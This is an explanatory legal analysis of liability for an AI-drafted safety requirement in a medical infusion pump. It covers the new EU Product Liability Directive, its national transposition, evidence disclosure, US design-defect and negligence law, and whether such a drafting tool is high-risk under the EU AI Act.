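*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the strict liability rules of 1985. It covers products that first reach the EU market or go into service after December 8, 2026. (The original text had December 9, until a correction in May 2026.) Products already on the market stay under the old rules, so both sets of rules will apply for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

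The patient has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The introductory recitals, in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), explain how to apply this, and several points matter for the pump:

- Expectations are particularly high for life-sustaining medical devices.
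- If one pump in a production series is defective, a court can treat the others as defective without examining them.
- A warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. A line in the manual about adult wards may therefore not protect the company if it could foresee that hospitals would use the pump for newborns.
- If a product exists to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm does, its failure to do so counts against it. The same reasoning could apply to a blockage alarm.

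The manufacturer is whoever develops or makes the product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under their own name. A company that hires a consultant to write its specification is therefore still the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the patient can also claim against its importer or its authorized representative in the EU.

Makers of defective components are liable too, but the sensor maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect comes from the pump's design or from the pump maker's instructions. If an AI tool drafted a wrong sensor requirement and the pump maker sent it to the sensor maker, that requirement could be the sensor maker's best evidence.

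The pump maker can't reduce its liability to the patient by showing that a third party, such as an AI company, contributed to the harm, and it can't exclude that liability by contract. Approving the requirement as an employee doesn't by itself make Carla a manufacturer. But the directive leaves national negligence law in place, and the patient could try to sue her under it.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

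A directive doesn't apply directly. Each member state has to write it into national law, in this case by December 9, 2026. At least four of the 27 had done so by late November:

| Country | Status |
|---|---|
| Hungary | Parliament adopted the law on December 16, 2025 |
| Lithuania | Parliament adopted the law on June 25, 2026 |
| Croatia | Completed on July 7, 2026 |
| Germany | Official gazette published the law on October 27, 2026 |

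The first three dates come from Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and the German date from A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated November 3, lists only Hungary and Croatia. That list looks out of date, but the article's prediction that many countries will miss the deadline is plausible. In August, twelve countries, including Germany, had draft laws, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. Rijksoverheid's *Meer bescherming en rechtszekerheid bij schade door gebrekkige producten* (2026) reports that the Dutch government had sent its bill to parliament by February, and Kosmo's *Schluss mit dem 500-Euro-Selbstbehalt* describes an Austrian draft still in consultation.

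If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, a patient generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. The old national law still applies, although judges have to interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

The directive doesn't bind the United Kingdom, except for Northern Ireland, which has to adopt it. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) describes a Law Commission consultation, open until January 14, 2027, on treating software and AI systems as products in the UK as well.

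### What a court can order the company to disclose

The patient probably knows nothing about the 90-second rule. Under the new directive, a patient who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the pump maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

The evidence can include documents that the company has to create by compiling what it already holds, though countries differ on this. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Denmark's draft expressly allows orders to create such documents, while Finland's limits these orders to how a party presents existing evidence.

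The court presumes that the pump is defective if the company withholds evidence it has to disclose, if the pump does not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the pump obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect.

In complicated cases, where the patient would still face excessive difficulties after disclosure, the court also presumes a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely. The recitals give an innovative medical device as an example of such complexity. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals set a lower threshold, and it is unclear whether the directive permits this. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

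For the 90-second rule, a provenance record would make this difference:

| Issue | Full record | No record |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure order | The company exports the entry for the rule | The company searches old emails and chat logs, and may have to compile them |
| Presumption for withheld evidence | Easy to avoid | Likely if the company overlooks or hides something it has |
| Presumption for excessive difficulty | Harder for the patient to obtain | Easier to obtain |
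| Negligence claim | Shows what Anna, Ben and Carla checked, or failed to check | The company has little beyond their memories |
| Claim against the AI provider | Shows the model version and its output | Hard to prove that the tool wrote the number |

The law is unsettled on what happens if the company never kept a record. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so on a literal reading, a company with no record hasn't withheld anything. But a judge might find that the patient faces excessive difficulties, because nobody can explain why the pump waits 90 seconds.

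A full record can also hurt the company. If it shows that Anna wrote "no source found" and Carla approved the rule anyway, the patient has strong evidence of negligence. Some companies may therefore write less down, but that would be a poor strategy under strict liability, because the patient can win by showing how much drug the pump releases, without proving negligence. The company would gain little protection and lose the evidence it needs to defend itself or find other dangerous requirements.

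Good records can also prevent lawsuits. At a German parliamentary hearing in April, the law professor Gerhard Wagner argued that the prospect of court-ordered disclosure gives companies a reason to show their evidence early and deter hopeless claims (Bundestag, *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet*, 2026).

Germany goes further than the directive by letting its courts order third parties, including suppliers and providers of software or services, to disclose evidence. A&O Shearman explains that a third party can refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and that failing to disclose evidence can lead to penalties but doesn't create a presumption of defect. A German court might therefore be able to order an AI company to disclose logs of the pump maker's sessions even if nobody has sued the AI company.

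The patient has three years to sue from when they learned, or should reasonably have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the pump went on the market, or 25 years if the injury took a long time to appear. If the company sells its last pump in 2032, it could face new claims until 2042, and in rare cases until 2057. It should keep the records for at least that long.

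### The state-of-the-art defense

The manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so it doesn't depend on what this company knew. Claiming that it had no way of knowing the AI tool had invented the number wouldn't qualify, because multiplying the flow rate by 90 seconds reveals the problem.

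The defense would probably fail even for the team that relied on the study with the stiffer tube, because that team could have measured its own tube. It better fits a case such as a drug that slowly changes the tube's plastic in a way no laboratory could have detected.

If the company can still send software updates to the pump, the pump remains under its control, and the company is also judged by what scientists learn later. Suppose researchers discover the plastic problem in 2029 and a lower alarm threshold would solve it. If the company left the old threshold in place, it can't defend itself by citing what was known in 2027.

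Countries may restrict or drop this defense. Freeman and colleagues list nine that have kept it in their laws or draft laws, sometimes with exceptions, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft omits it.

### Can the patient claim against the AI tool's provider?

The new directive treats software as a product even when customers only use it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. So the drafting tool is probably a product, but it isn't a component of the pump, because a component has to be integrated into the pump or interconnected with it, and the tool never leaves the engineers' computers. The patient would have to argue that the tool is itself a defective product that caused the injury.

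The main obstacle to a product liability claim is that the recitals to the European Union's new product liability rules exclude information from the definition of a product. A requirement such as "Ignore pressure rises that last less than 90 seconds" looks a lot like information. The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar case under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Kosmo's account of the Austrian draft and Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* both take a similar view of bad answers from chatbots.

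The patient's lawyer could reply that a newspaper doesn't generate its advice by running software. The claim would then be about how the tool works, for example that it presents invented limits as if they had a source. The provider's advertising would matter too, because a chatbot that comes with a warning to check everything creates lower expectations than a product sold as safe for medical requirements.

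The directive also covers digital files that control machines, such as a design file for a 3D printer. A requirement is further removed from the finished product than such a file, because engineers have to interpret it. The argument that the directive covers requirements would be stronger if an AI agent turned its own requirement into code that went straight into the pump.

The patient would still have to show that the tool's defect caused the injury, even though Anna and Carla had both accepted the number. Such a claim would probably fail at present. No court could have decided the question under the new rules before they applied to any products. The patient could still bring a negligence claim under national law.

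### What the manufacturer could recover

A company that has compensated the patient can seek reimbursement from others who are liable under the European Union's directive. If the AI provider isn't liable to the patient, the pump maker can't use this right against it and has to rely on their contract or on general national law. The pump maker can't bring its own claim under the directive either, because only individuals can, and the directive doesn't cover lost profits.

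Standard contracts for business software usually make the customer responsible for checking the output, exclude indirect losses and cap the provider's total liability, often at about a year's fees. AI providers commonly offer to cover some copyright claims, but that cover doesn't extend to injuries to patients. Suppose the pump maker pays €60,000 a year for the tool and owes patients €3 million. Even if it proves that the provider breached the contract, a cap of one year's fees limits recovery to 2 percent of the loss.

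National law may override some of these clauses. German courts, for example, restrict how far standard terms can limit liability, even between businesses. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap for specific promises, such as notice before the model changes. Reed Smith advises companies to review indemnities, recourse and access to information in their supplier contracts now. A small company may find it easier to get insurance that covers AI-assisted design work than to get better terms from a large AI provider.

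### The United States

US product liability is mostly state law, and states use different tests for a design defect. Under the test in the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of the law, the patient has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it. For the pump, the alternative is simply to delete the 90-second rule. Under the older consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. This test is harder to apply to a pump because few patients know how a pump handles pressure. California uses both tests.

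The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that patients generally can't bring state-law design claims over medical devices that passed the FDA's full premarket approval. Most infusion pumps go through a lighter clearance procedure, which doesn't usually protect manufacturers from such claims.

In a negligence case, the engineers have to show the care that a reasonably competent engineer would have taken in the same situation. Usually other engineers testify about what that is. The judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

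B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Five minutes spent tracing a value costs about $8 at $100 an hour. If an untraced safety value has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $2 million injury (invented figures), P × L is $200, so skipping the check is negligent. Courts rarely do the arithmetic, but the formula shows why it is hard to justify skipping a cheap check.

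Following common practice isn't a complete defense. In a 1932 case about tugboats that had no working radios to receive storm warnings, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting a sensible precaution. A jury could therefore find it negligent to skim AI drafts even if most companies do so.

Recent rulings on professionals who relied on AI output mostly concern court documents. In January 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota excluded a statement by a Stanford misinformation expert because it cited two articles that GPT-4o had made up. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief full of invented quotations. Both professionals had to answer for the errors even though AI had produced them. A judge might treat an engineer the same way, but these decisions concerned evidence and sanctions, and they don't establish what an engineer must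 check in an AI-drafted requirement, which appears to be an open question.

A claim against the AI provider faces the same obstacle as in Europe. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, because the ideas in a book aren't a product. The court said the case differed from earlier ones about faulty aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. The patient's lawyer would compare the drafting tool to a chart, and the provider's lawyer would compare it to the book. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. That was a preliminary ruling about a consumer app, so it settles little for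 engineering tools.

### Is a drafting tool high-risk under the EU AI Act?

An AI tool that only drafts requirements is almost certainly not high-risk under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and a system can become high-risk in two ways.

One way for an AI system to be high-risk under the Act is to be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or to be such a product itself, if an outside body has to assess the product. The Act's definition of a safety component includes components whose failure endangers people's health. A wrong requirement can endanger health, but the tool isn't a component of the pump. It isn't a medical device either, because its purpose is to help engineers write. An AI model inside the pump that decides when to sound the alarm could well be high-risk.

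The other way for an AI tool to be high-risk is to serve a listed purpose, such as hiring, education, law enforcement or the operation of critical infrastructure. Engineering design isn't on the list, but monitoring and evaluating workers is. A company should therefore be careful about having the tool score how many planted errors each reviewer catches and using the scores in performance reviews. That could make the tool high-risk because it affects the reviewers' jobs, even though drafting an alarm limit that could kill a patient does not.
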